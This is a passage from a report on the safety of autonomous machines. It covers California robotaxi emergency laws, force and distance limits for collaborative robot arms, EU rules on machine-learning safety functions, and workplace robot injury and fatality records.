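California's rules mostly concern emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, the state law AB 1777 has required companies to give emergency workers a 24-hour priority phone line and a way to talk to remote staff through the car (FOX 11, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). A person must answer the line within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes one dispatcher spent on hold. In August, the state utilities commission also approved Waymo's revised procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

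A second law, SB 1246, signed by the governor on 30 September 2026, goes further, but most of it takes effect only in July 2028. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies will need technicians who can go to an incident and must notify local governments when a whole system fails. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that companies will also face penalties if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. That threshold would cover the ambulance in San Francisco, but it is lenient, since a patient in cardiac arrest may have only a few minutes.

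The law also regulates where remote staff work. An early version would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States, according to a summary by the California Legislature. The version sent to the governor required this of remote drivers, according to Senator Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, so the rule may well not cover its assistants in the Philippines.

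The distance between Waymo's remote assistants and its cars gets more attention than it deserves. One San Francisco supervisor asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency, but the distance adds a tenth of a second, which matters little when a car has been waiting for minutes. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. A better reason for concern is that foreign staff may know less about American roads and signals. Regulators could address this by testing all remote assistants, wherever they work.

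The early version of SB 1246 also called for at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet, that would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. In the invented example, they could clear 2,000 requests a minute, far more than any of the blackout scenarios produced, but on a normal day they would be busy only 5% of the time. They would get little practice, and Bainbridge's warnings about operators who mostly wait would begin to apply. The Legal 500's list of the signed law's main requirements includes no ratio. A limit on how long a car may block traffic while it waits for an answer would address the problem more directly, and companies could meet it with more staff, fewer cars or better software.

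Most federal rules are still only planned. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that driverless cars were repeatedly interfering with first responders, and told them to prioritize fixing this. In September, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles that creates no new binding obligations. Senator Markey's office has promised a bill that would set standards for where remote staff are located, what qualifications they need, and how much delay is allowed in their connection to the cars.

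## Collaborative robot arms: limits on force, speed and distance

A factory robot arm can hit the person beside it in a fraction of a second, while a remote assistant can take several seconds to answer a waiting car. No supervisor could intervene in time, so the arm's control system has to protect the person by itself, either by stopping before contact or by moving gently enough that contact does no harm.

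### From fences to collaborative applications

Factories traditionally kept robot arms behind fences, with gates that stopped the robot when opened. European law doesn't require a fence. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design moving parts so that contact can't lead to accidents, or to fit guards or protective devices where a risk remains. One example of a protective device is a laser scanner that stops the arm when someone comes near.

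Manufacturers usually show that they meet such requirements by following a technical standard. Standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission has listed one as harmonised, regulators presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers.

ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016, set out four ways for people and robot arms to share a space. The robot can stand still while a person is within reach, or the person can guide it by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm keeps moving but slows or stops as the person gets closer. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch the person as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits.

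In February 2025, ISO published new editions of its main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*. The new editions include the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. They require more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function is a machine function, such as a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

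The 2025 text uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, an application includes the robot and its gripper, the objects it handles, the task program and any supporting machinery. The change makes sense because whether a robot is safe depends on how it is used. An arm that stops at a light touch is still dangerous if it holds a knife, and a large welding robot can work without a fence if a scanner reliably stops it in time.

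Risks are harder to assess for robots that take spoken or written instructions. A company can assess an arm that always moves the same plastic housings. But if a VLA controls the arm, someone can ask it to fetch scissors, which the assessment didn't cover.

European experts still disagree about when manufacturers can do without physical guards. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected to a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risks, because it allows alternatives where guards are impractical. France considers this incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. The experts agreed only that the draft needs improvement. The objection is probably less serious for robot arms than it sounds, because the Regulation requires guards for transmission parts such as belts and gears but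 accepts either guards or protective devices for the parts that do the work.

### Speed and separation monitoring

The robot must stay far enough away to stop before the person reaches it, even if they walk straight towards it:

protective distance = person's approach + robot's travel while reacting + robot's travel while braking + allowances.

The minimum distance between a person and the robot has to allow for the person approaching while the robot reacts and brakes. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The distance also includes allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

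Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds, with allowances of 0.3 metres. Its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s, so it travels another 0.15 metres. The last column adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time for a slow learned detector:

| Part of the distance | 0.1 s reaction | 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
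| Robot's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective distance | 1.19 m | 1.71 m |

Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot are closing at 2.6 m/s.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a minimum separation of only 0.236 metres between a person and a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, moving at 5 m/s. The figure leaves out the allowances for the person's position and reach, and assumes that the arm reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 5 centimetres. An arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in the paper's stopping time of 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second has 33 milliseconds between pictures, so an arm that relies on one cannot consistently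 react in 4 milliseconds.

The simplest systems divide the floor into zones. In the version that *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red one. A system can also turn the formula round and calculate the highest speed the robot may use at each distance. With the same braking rate and allowances as in the example, the limits are:

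| Distance to the person | Fastest speed, 0.1 s reaction | Fastest speed, 0.3 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.71 m | 1.54 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.19 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.52 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

At 80 centimetres, roughly an arm's length, the robot with the slow detector can barely move. A more accurate but slower detector may therefore make a robot less useful.

### Power and force limiting

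When people and robots handle the same part, separating them isn't practical, so the arm has to be safe to touch. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. For each place, the limit is the 75th percentile of the results, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. The limits on total force come from a review of earlier injury research and are meant to allow nothing worse than a bruise.

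The specification turns these limits into a maximum speed by treating the collision as a mass hitting a spring. The spring is the body region, with stiffness k. The reduced mass μ combines the effective masses of the body region and the robot:

μ = (body mass × robot mass) / (body mass + robot mass).

At a closing speed v, the collision has energy ½μv². A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. If all the collision energy goes into the spring, the two are equal, and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

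v = F/√(μk).

For the hand, the specification gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The force limit is 140 N for steady pressing and twice that, 280 N, for a brief impact. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. This makes μ 0.57 kg and the highest speed 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.36 m/s. The same robot has different limits for other parts of the body:

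| Body region | Effective mass | Stiffness | Force limit for a brief impact | Fastest closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75,000 N/m | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Forearm | 2 kg | 40,000 N/m | 320 N | 1.24 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25,000 N/m | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |

The speed limit is highest for contact with a hand, because a hand is light and the robot knocks it aside. A hand resting on a table can't move away, so the robot's full 10 kg counts toward the impact and the speed limit drops to 0.32 m/s. The arm must also stop pushing, because the force limit falls to 140 N once contact lasts more than about half a second.

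These limits apply to closing speed, so a person's own movement counts towards them. If someone reaches towards the arm at 1 m/s, the arm may approach their free hand at only 0.36 m/s.

The force limit alone offers little protection against sharp objects. If the arm holds a screwdriver with a tip of 5 square millimetres, a force of 280 N produces a pressure of 5,600 N/cm², while the limit for a brief impact on the back of the hand is about 400 N/cm². To stay within that limit, the arm would have to move at less than 0.1 m/s. A blade can cut at much lower forces, so designers have to cover it or keep people away from it.

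The limits are also less precise than they look. They are based largely on one study of healthy adults, which is weak evidence about older people, and pain is only a proxy for injury. Designers still have to prevent contact with the face, including the eyes, wherever practicable. The formula doesn't cover other hazards, such as a hot workpiece or a heavy part that slips from the gripper.

A robot can combine the two methods. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) demonstrated this with a KUKA arm and a depth camera that located points on the person's body. At 1.58 metres from the person, the arm slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the force limits. Measuring the distance between points on the body and points on the arm restricted the robot less than drawing one large zone around its base. The system's weakness was that it could misjudge where a hand was if something blocked the camera's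 view.

### Where learned components can go

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 technical report from ISO/IEC, distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using AI to control equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe. These two uses need very different evidence.

In the second arrangement, a learned policy proposes a movement and a separate safety controller checks it. If a VLA commands 1.5 m/s towards a shelf while a person is 1.19 metres away, the controller in the example above cuts the speed to 1 m/s. If the person comes too close, it stops the arm. The controller needs no information about the VLA's goal, and it works the same way after an update to the model. The policy can still fail at its task, but engineers can determine how fast the arm may move near a person without estimating how often the policy will fail. The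 person's protection from a collision also doesn't depend on whether they trust the robot too much or too little.

However, this controller checks only movement. It would let the arm pour boiling water over someone's hand, or pass them a knife blade-first, as long as the arm moved at a permitted speed. It also works only if stopping is safe, which may not be true for a two-legged robot.

A learned detector inside the safety function is a harder case. Designers might want one because a scanner that sweeps a single plane can't distinguish a person from a trolley or track a hand above the table. But if the detector misses somebody, the robot doesn't slow down. Engineers commonly require robot safety functions to reach performance level d in ISO 13849, which means fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. To be 95% confident that a detector meets that rate, a company would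 have to run it for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot 342 years. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but only if their workplaces resemble those where the detector will be used, and retraining the model would restart the count.

A second channel gives less protection against a neural network's errors than against hardware faults. Worn relays and broken wires fail more or less at random, so the second channel will usually still work when the first fails. A neural network that misses a kneeling person in one image will probably miss them in the next, and a second network trained on similar pictures may miss them too.

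One compromise is to have a conventional scanner set the robot's maximum speed and allow the learned detector only to lower it. If the detector misses a person, the robot is still as safe as it would be with the scanner alone, and a false alarm only slows the work. The drawback is that the detector can't let the robot work faster than the scanner allows.

### Predicting where the person will go

Many people who walk past a robot aren't heading towards it, and a robot that could predict their movements would waste less time slowing down. In the earlier example, the person's assumed approach accounts for 0.64 metres of the 1.19-metre protective distance. If a learned model could reliably establish that the person would stay where they were, that distance would fall to 0.55 metres.

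But the 1.6 m/s assumption is there in case the person does something unexpected. An arm that has kept only 0.55 metres away can't stop in time if the person turns and steps towards it. Similarly, Uber's software in Tempe wrongly predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

Using predictions to choose the robot's route is safer. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes how to plan fast movements when the person's position is uncertain, treating the distance and force rules as limits on the robot's speed. Suppose a short route takes 2 seconds but passes a workbench, where the arm must wait 5 seconds if someone is standing there, while a longer route always takes 3 seconds. The short route is faster on average if the chance of finding someone at the bench is below 20%. If the model wrongly predicts an empty bench, the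 conventional safety layer still makes the robot wait, so it finishes 4 seconds later than it would have on the longer route.

This arrangement limits how much prediction can help, because the robot must still slow down near a person who is about to walk away. The benefit depends on how predictable people are in each workplace. A model can learn much more from someone who repeats the same assembly steps all day than from a maintenance worker who arrives once a month.

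### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation treats a learned safety function more strictly than a learned policy paired with a conventional safety function. Its list of high-risk products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such systems built in. According to a European Parliament summary, these products must undergo an independent assessment. For a machine, the assessment covers only the built-in system. A robot with a learned grasping policy and a conventional protective stop is therefore not in this category, which gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of the safety function.

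The Regulation's definitions don't explain what "self-evolving" means. Its literal meaning is that a system keeps changing after it goes into use. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* reads the term more broadly, so that a model with fixed parameters may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but the law firm Gowling WLG reaches a similar conclusion in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). It expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need independent certification.

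The Regulation's wording favours the literal reading, since it refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the intended evolution of its behaviour. But its purpose favours the broad reading, because the criteria for the strictest category include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Both criteria apply to a neural network whether or not it keeps learning.

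For now, the choice may make little practical difference, because the manufacturer would probably need an outside assessor under either reading. A frozen camera detector would at least count as a device that detects people, a second high-risk category. Manufacturers can certify those devices themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), no harmonised standards for AI exist yet under the Regulation.

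The Regulation also limits what self-evolving machines may do, including those whose safety functions are conventional:

- They must not act outside their defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct them at all times.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that it is kept for a year.

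The first rule suits a robot with a fixed assembly job better than a general-purpose one. A manufacturer can define a movement space for almost any arm, but can hardly define the task of a robot meant to do whatever its user asks.

Under another clause, which is directly relevant to supervisors, designers are to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is close to what Bainbridge recommended in 1983. A robot that is safe only while somebody watches it continuously would be hard to reconcile with the clause.

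### The July 2026 amendments and the missing standards

The EU's AI Act was also due to apply its rules for high-risk AI to safety systems in machinery, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 exempted machinery from most of the Act. Its recitals give possible overlap between the two sets of rules as the reason. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

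Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on matters such as training data and quality management. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognize the driver's colleague and leaves no record of why. The criticism is fair, but workers would have had to wait for protection even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act, because the same amendments postponed the Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require some records of safety decisions, at least for systems that count as self-evolving. The bigger risk is that the Commission finishes late or writes weaker requirements.

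Manufacturers have little official guidance in the meantime. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of a guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. The editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The guide won't be legally binding even when complete.

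International standards are not much further along. The 2024 technical report offers guidance but sets no requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions around AI. A listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the third part of the series, which contains worked examples, was still a draft when a round of comments closed in April 2026. From January 2027, assessors may therefore have to decide whether a learned detector is safe enough when no harmonised standard specifies how to test it.

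## What injury records from factories and warehouses show

Limits on force, speed and distance protect people who work beside a robot that is running normally. But many of the people robots have killed had gone into the robot's space because it wasn't running normally, to fix a fault, clear a jam or tidy up.

### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford worker in Michigan, was the first person known to have been killed by a robot. In January 1979 he climbed to the third level of an automated storage area, where a one-ton transfer vehicle hit him from behind and crushed him. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, records that he had gone in to investigate a malfunction, while Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that the inventory system had a fault and he was fetching parts by hand. The machine kept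 running, and nobody found him for half an hour.

The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that his family argued the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded $10 million against the manufacturer, Litton, which settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. Litton claimed that Ford had promised to train its workers well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such losses. The court didn't decide whether Ford had kept its promises.

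Locking out a machine means cutting its power and securing the switch so that nobody can restart it while someone is inside. This is the strictest form of handover, because the machine can't resume control. Without a lockout, a person who approaches a motionless robot is relying on it to stay still, but a robot that is waiting for a signal can look exactly like one that is switched off.

Fences alone didn't keep workers safe. Posch describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker who climbed over a safety fence instead of opening it. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. Urada's colleagues didn't know how to turn the robot off. In 1984, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

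### Counting deaths and injuries

Which of these was the first robot-related death depends on what counts as a robot. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) called the 1984 case the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier.

Later researchers have had the same difficulty because the official injury codes had no separate category for robots. They search short written descriptions of accidents for words such as "robot" and then read the matches. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths this way, though Layne thinks his search missed some. An earlier search at the same agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according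 to the trade magazine ISHN. The earlier search found more deaths in a shorter period, so the total depends heavily on the search terms and on who decides what to include. For example, Layne's rules would include a fatal fall during robot maintenance, but they exclude accidents in which the robot was only part of the victim's usual job.

Three other sets of records cover injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen searched the severe injury reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024). Suresh, Konda and colleagues had three people read each possible robot-related claim to Ohio's state insurer for *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (2026). *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* analyses accidents reported in South Korea.

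| Records | Period | Robot cases | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | Fatal injuries at work |
| US severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 | Amputations, loss of an eye and hospital admissions |
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | Claims of any severity to an insurer that covers about two-thirds of workers |
| South Korean accidents | 2009–2019 | 369 | Reported accidents that injured operators |

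The American severe injury reports cover only the 32 of 54 states and territories under federal enforcement, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which also uses them. They leave out Michigan, which had six of the 41 deaths Layne counted.

Most cases involved robots fixed in place: 34 of the 41 deaths, 54 of the 77 severe accidents and 937 of the Ohio claims. In the severe injury reports, fixed robots mainly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Most of the accidents were in manufacturing: 32 of the 41 deaths, 808 of the Ohio claims and 355 of the 369 South Korean accidents. South Korean manufacturers also used 89% of the country's industrial robots.

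The Ohio claims are the best guide to everyday injuries, most of which are minor. About 85% of claimants missed no more than seven days of work. Contact with an object or machine accounted for only 58% of the claims. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading the machine, accounted for another 21%, and falls, slips and trips for 11%. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power. A limit on how hard an arm may push would have prevented few of these injuries.

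Six claims for permanent total disability made up almost half of the total cost of $8.3 million. Falls, slips and trips cost an average of about $21,500 per claim, nearly three times the overall average.

### What people were doing

In Layne's data, 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions give details for 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for the cause of a fault. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him.

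Maintenance was probably involved in more than 24 of the 41 deaths. It appears in 8 of the 19 deaths from the first half of the period and 16 of the 22 from the second half, when the written descriptions were more detailed. Older research from Japan and Sweden that Layne mentions also found that many injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming.

Maintenance must also be far more dangerous per hour than ordinary work, because people spend much less time on it, though nobody recorded how much less. If maintenance took up 10% of the hours people spent near robots, it would be about 13 times as deadly per hour as other work near robots, based on Layne's figures. At 2%, it would be about 69 times as deadly.

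Learned robots could make this worse if they drop or jam things more often, because people would have to enter the robot's space more often, and each visit is a chance to skip the lockout. Suppose locking out a robot takes five minutes and clearing a jam takes 20 seconds. A worker who clears ten jams a shift would spend 50 minutes on lockouts to do about three minutes of work. Many people would start reaching in without locking out the robot, and they usually wouldn't get hurt.

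Injuries from collaborative arms, which are designed to work beside people, are harder to assess. Suresh and colleagues classify 815 of the Ohio claims (75.7%) as collaborative, but many of these may not involve such arms. Their category covers applications such as welding, assembly and material handling, so an ordinary welding robot can qualify. They could confirm that the robot had no cage in only 336 claims. The claims also go back to 2001, before collaborative arms were common. Most of Layne's cases appear to involve traditional industrial robots.

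These records contain almost no evidence about learned control. They have no field for the type of software, and all of them end by 2022, before companies had deployed many VLAs. The Ohio study, published in March 2026, is the newest, but its data stop in 2020. In June 2026, NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* still referred readers to Layne for robot deaths, and his data stop in 2017. Layne reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots, which would make later counts much easier.

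### Whether injuries fall when robots arrive

Accident records can show how robots hurt people but not how many injuries they prevent. A robot that takes over a press may save several fingers a year, but accident databases include only injuries that happened.

Robot-related injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped, which is plausible, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee counts. Ohio also lost many factory jobs over those two decades, and the pandemic disrupted work in 2020. On the other hand, robots became more common, which should have increased claims.

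*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) estimated the overall effect of robots on injuries by comparing American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. The researchers estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots, then compared exposure with injury rates at individual workplaces. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers.

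EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) gives one standard deviation as 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers. Taken literally, this means that 1.34 extra robots would prevent 12 injuries a year among 1,000 workers, or about nine per robot, which is hard to believe. The result is probably so high because the exposure figure spreads robots over everyone who works in an area, including teachers and shop assistants, while the robots are mostly in factories. If a tenth of the workers were in factories and all the robots were there too, each robot would prevent about one injury a year, which is much more reasonable.

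An earlier version of the study supports this reading. Gihleb and colleagues found that injuries fell by about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors that used few robots. They also followed individual German workers over time and found that a one standard deviation change in robot exposure led to a 4% decline in the physical demands of their jobs and a 5% decline in disability.

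Fewer injuries at work don't necessarily mean better health. American areas more exposed to robots also had more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. A worker who loses a dangerous job to a robot can no longer be injured in it, but may be worse off overall. The timing of the effect on injuries may also differ between countries. Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries in which injury rates rose during the first years of robot use and fell later.

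### Faster work at Amazon

The economic studies average over many kinds of workplace. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, mobile robots typically bring shelves to workers, who stand and pick items instead of walking the aisles. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study of these warehouses by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran. They separated severe injuries, such as broken bones and traumatic falls, from less severe ones.

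Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* describes a study of more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. The study found 40% fewer severe injuries in warehouses with robots, but a sharp rise in less severe ones. Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries*, a page of legal information and a weaker source, puts that rise at 77%.

These two changes can add up to more injuries overall. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 2 severe and 6 lesser injuries a year per 100 workers. With robots, it would have 1.2 severe and 10.6 lesser ones, so the total would rise from 8 to 11.8. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a lesser one.

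The proposed explanation is that robots remove some dangerous tasks but speed up the remaining ones. Walking between shelves gave workers' arms and backs a rest. When robots bring the shelves to them, workers repeat the same reaches and lifts almost continuously, and software may track their time away from the task. George Mason University mentions productivity gains of two to four times.

Suppose each worker's picking rate triples and the risk of injury per item falls by half. The warehouse can truthfully report half as many injuries per million items. But each worker's risk per hour rises by 50%, because they handle three times as many items. A company that counts injuries per item and a union that counts them per worker could reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

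Journalists and unions had already reported higher injury rates at the robotic warehouses. Engadget reports that the news site Reveal found a 50% higher rate of serious injuries there than at Amazon's other warehouses between 2016 and 2019. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put the rate at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at warehouses without robots. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, reports this figure and Reveal's finding that the rate at the warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived.

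Amazon disagrees. Its chief robotics technologist told Fortune (2019) that worker safety was the top priority and that ergonomics was part of the design from the beginning. Amazon later reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to missed work than its other sites.

Part of this conflict comes from differing definitions. The coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker must take time off or move to lighter duties. A strained wrist that puts someone on light duty for a month is serious by that definition, but it isn't a lost-time injury and may not be severe in Burtch and colleagues' sense. Robots could therefore increase the coalition's figure while reducing lost-time injuries. Definitions don't explain why Amazon also reports fewer recordable injuries, since that category includes light-duty cases. The lower figure may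 reflect real improvements between 2019 and 2022, or differences between the two groups of warehouses unrelated to robots, such as their age or what they store.

The study by Burtch and colleagues is more informative than either side's averages because it separates injuries that moved in opposite directions. However, it covers only one company, and warehouses with robots can differ from those without them in other ways. Protective stops cannot prevent injuries that build up over thousands of ordinary movements. If work pace is the cause, much of the harm is avoidable, because managers could use the same robots and set lower picking quotas.

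### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

Robots can also endanger people who are nowhere near them. On 16 July 2021, a fire started at the online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London. The company said a collision between three robots caused it (Bateman, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, 2021). The fire brigade had at first said the cause was unclear (Logistics Matters, *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC*, 2021).

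About 800 staff left the Ocado warehouse before firefighters arrived, according to the London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Around 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Nobody reported an injury. Ocado told Retail Insight Network that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid the robots run on. Ocado Group (2021) said the site was operating again two days after the fire began.

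The methods that protect people from robot arms would not have prevented this fire or protected staff from the smoke and flames. Keeping robots a safe distance from people doesn't stop the robots from hitting one another. A safety assessment for a fleet therefore has to cover collisions between robots as well as collisions with people. The fire wouldn't appear in any of the injury datasets above, even though 800 people had to leave the building.

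### What no injuries can prove

Injury rates can't be calculated without a measure of exposure, which these records mostly lack. The most useful measure would be the hours people spend within reach of a robot, broken down by task. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years of his study and 22 in the last 13. Meanwhile, the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed the same trend, deaths per robot probably fell a good deal. That could be because robots became safer or because fewer people went near each one. If fewer people went near them, the decline would not be evidence that robots without fences are safe.

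Recording near misses would help because they accumulate faster than injuries. A factory might have no injuries in a year but 200 emergency stops by a robot arm with somebody inside its protective distance. Engineers could compare that number before and after a software update. They would have to log the stops automatically, because a count based on workers' reports would fall if people stopped reporting.

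Companies often have only a record without injuries to show. The rule of three gives the highest injury rate that such a record can't rule out. If injuries happen independently at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e⁻ʳⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below about 3/n.

Suppose ten people each work beside robots for 2,000 hours in a year and nobody gets hurt. That makes 20,000 hours, so the true rate could still be as high as 3/20,000, or one injury every 6,667 hours. The table converts such limits into injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, who together work about 200,000 hours:

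| Hours without an injury | Highest rate still plausible, per 100 workers a year |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30 |
| 200,000 | 3 |
| 600,000 | 1 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.1 |

The coalition's rate for Amazon's robotic warehouses was 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers. A company with 20,000 hours without a serious injury therefore can't show that its robots are any safer than that. Estimating the risk of death takes far more data. To be confident that its robots kill fewer than one in 100,000 workers a year, a company would need 300,000 worker-years without a death.

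The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful if the software keeps changing. If 100 people work beside robots for a year without injury, the limit is 3 per 100 workers. But if the manufacturer replaces the learned policy every month, each version has a record of only about 16,700 hours, and the limit for the latest version is about 36 per 100. The company can combine the twelve months only if it has other evidence that the updates didn't make the robots more dangerous.

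## The Digit 5 humanoid: working near people without a barrier

Agility Robotics, a company in Oregon, says its two-legged Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours in customers' factories and warehouses. The robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are very weak evidence of what happens when a person stands next to a Digit. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, designed to work near people without a barrier.

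### What Agility claims

According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 can load machines, sort parts and inspect items, while its predecessor was known mainly for stacking plastic bins. Agility's chief business officer argues that a warehouse can't put a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres in total.

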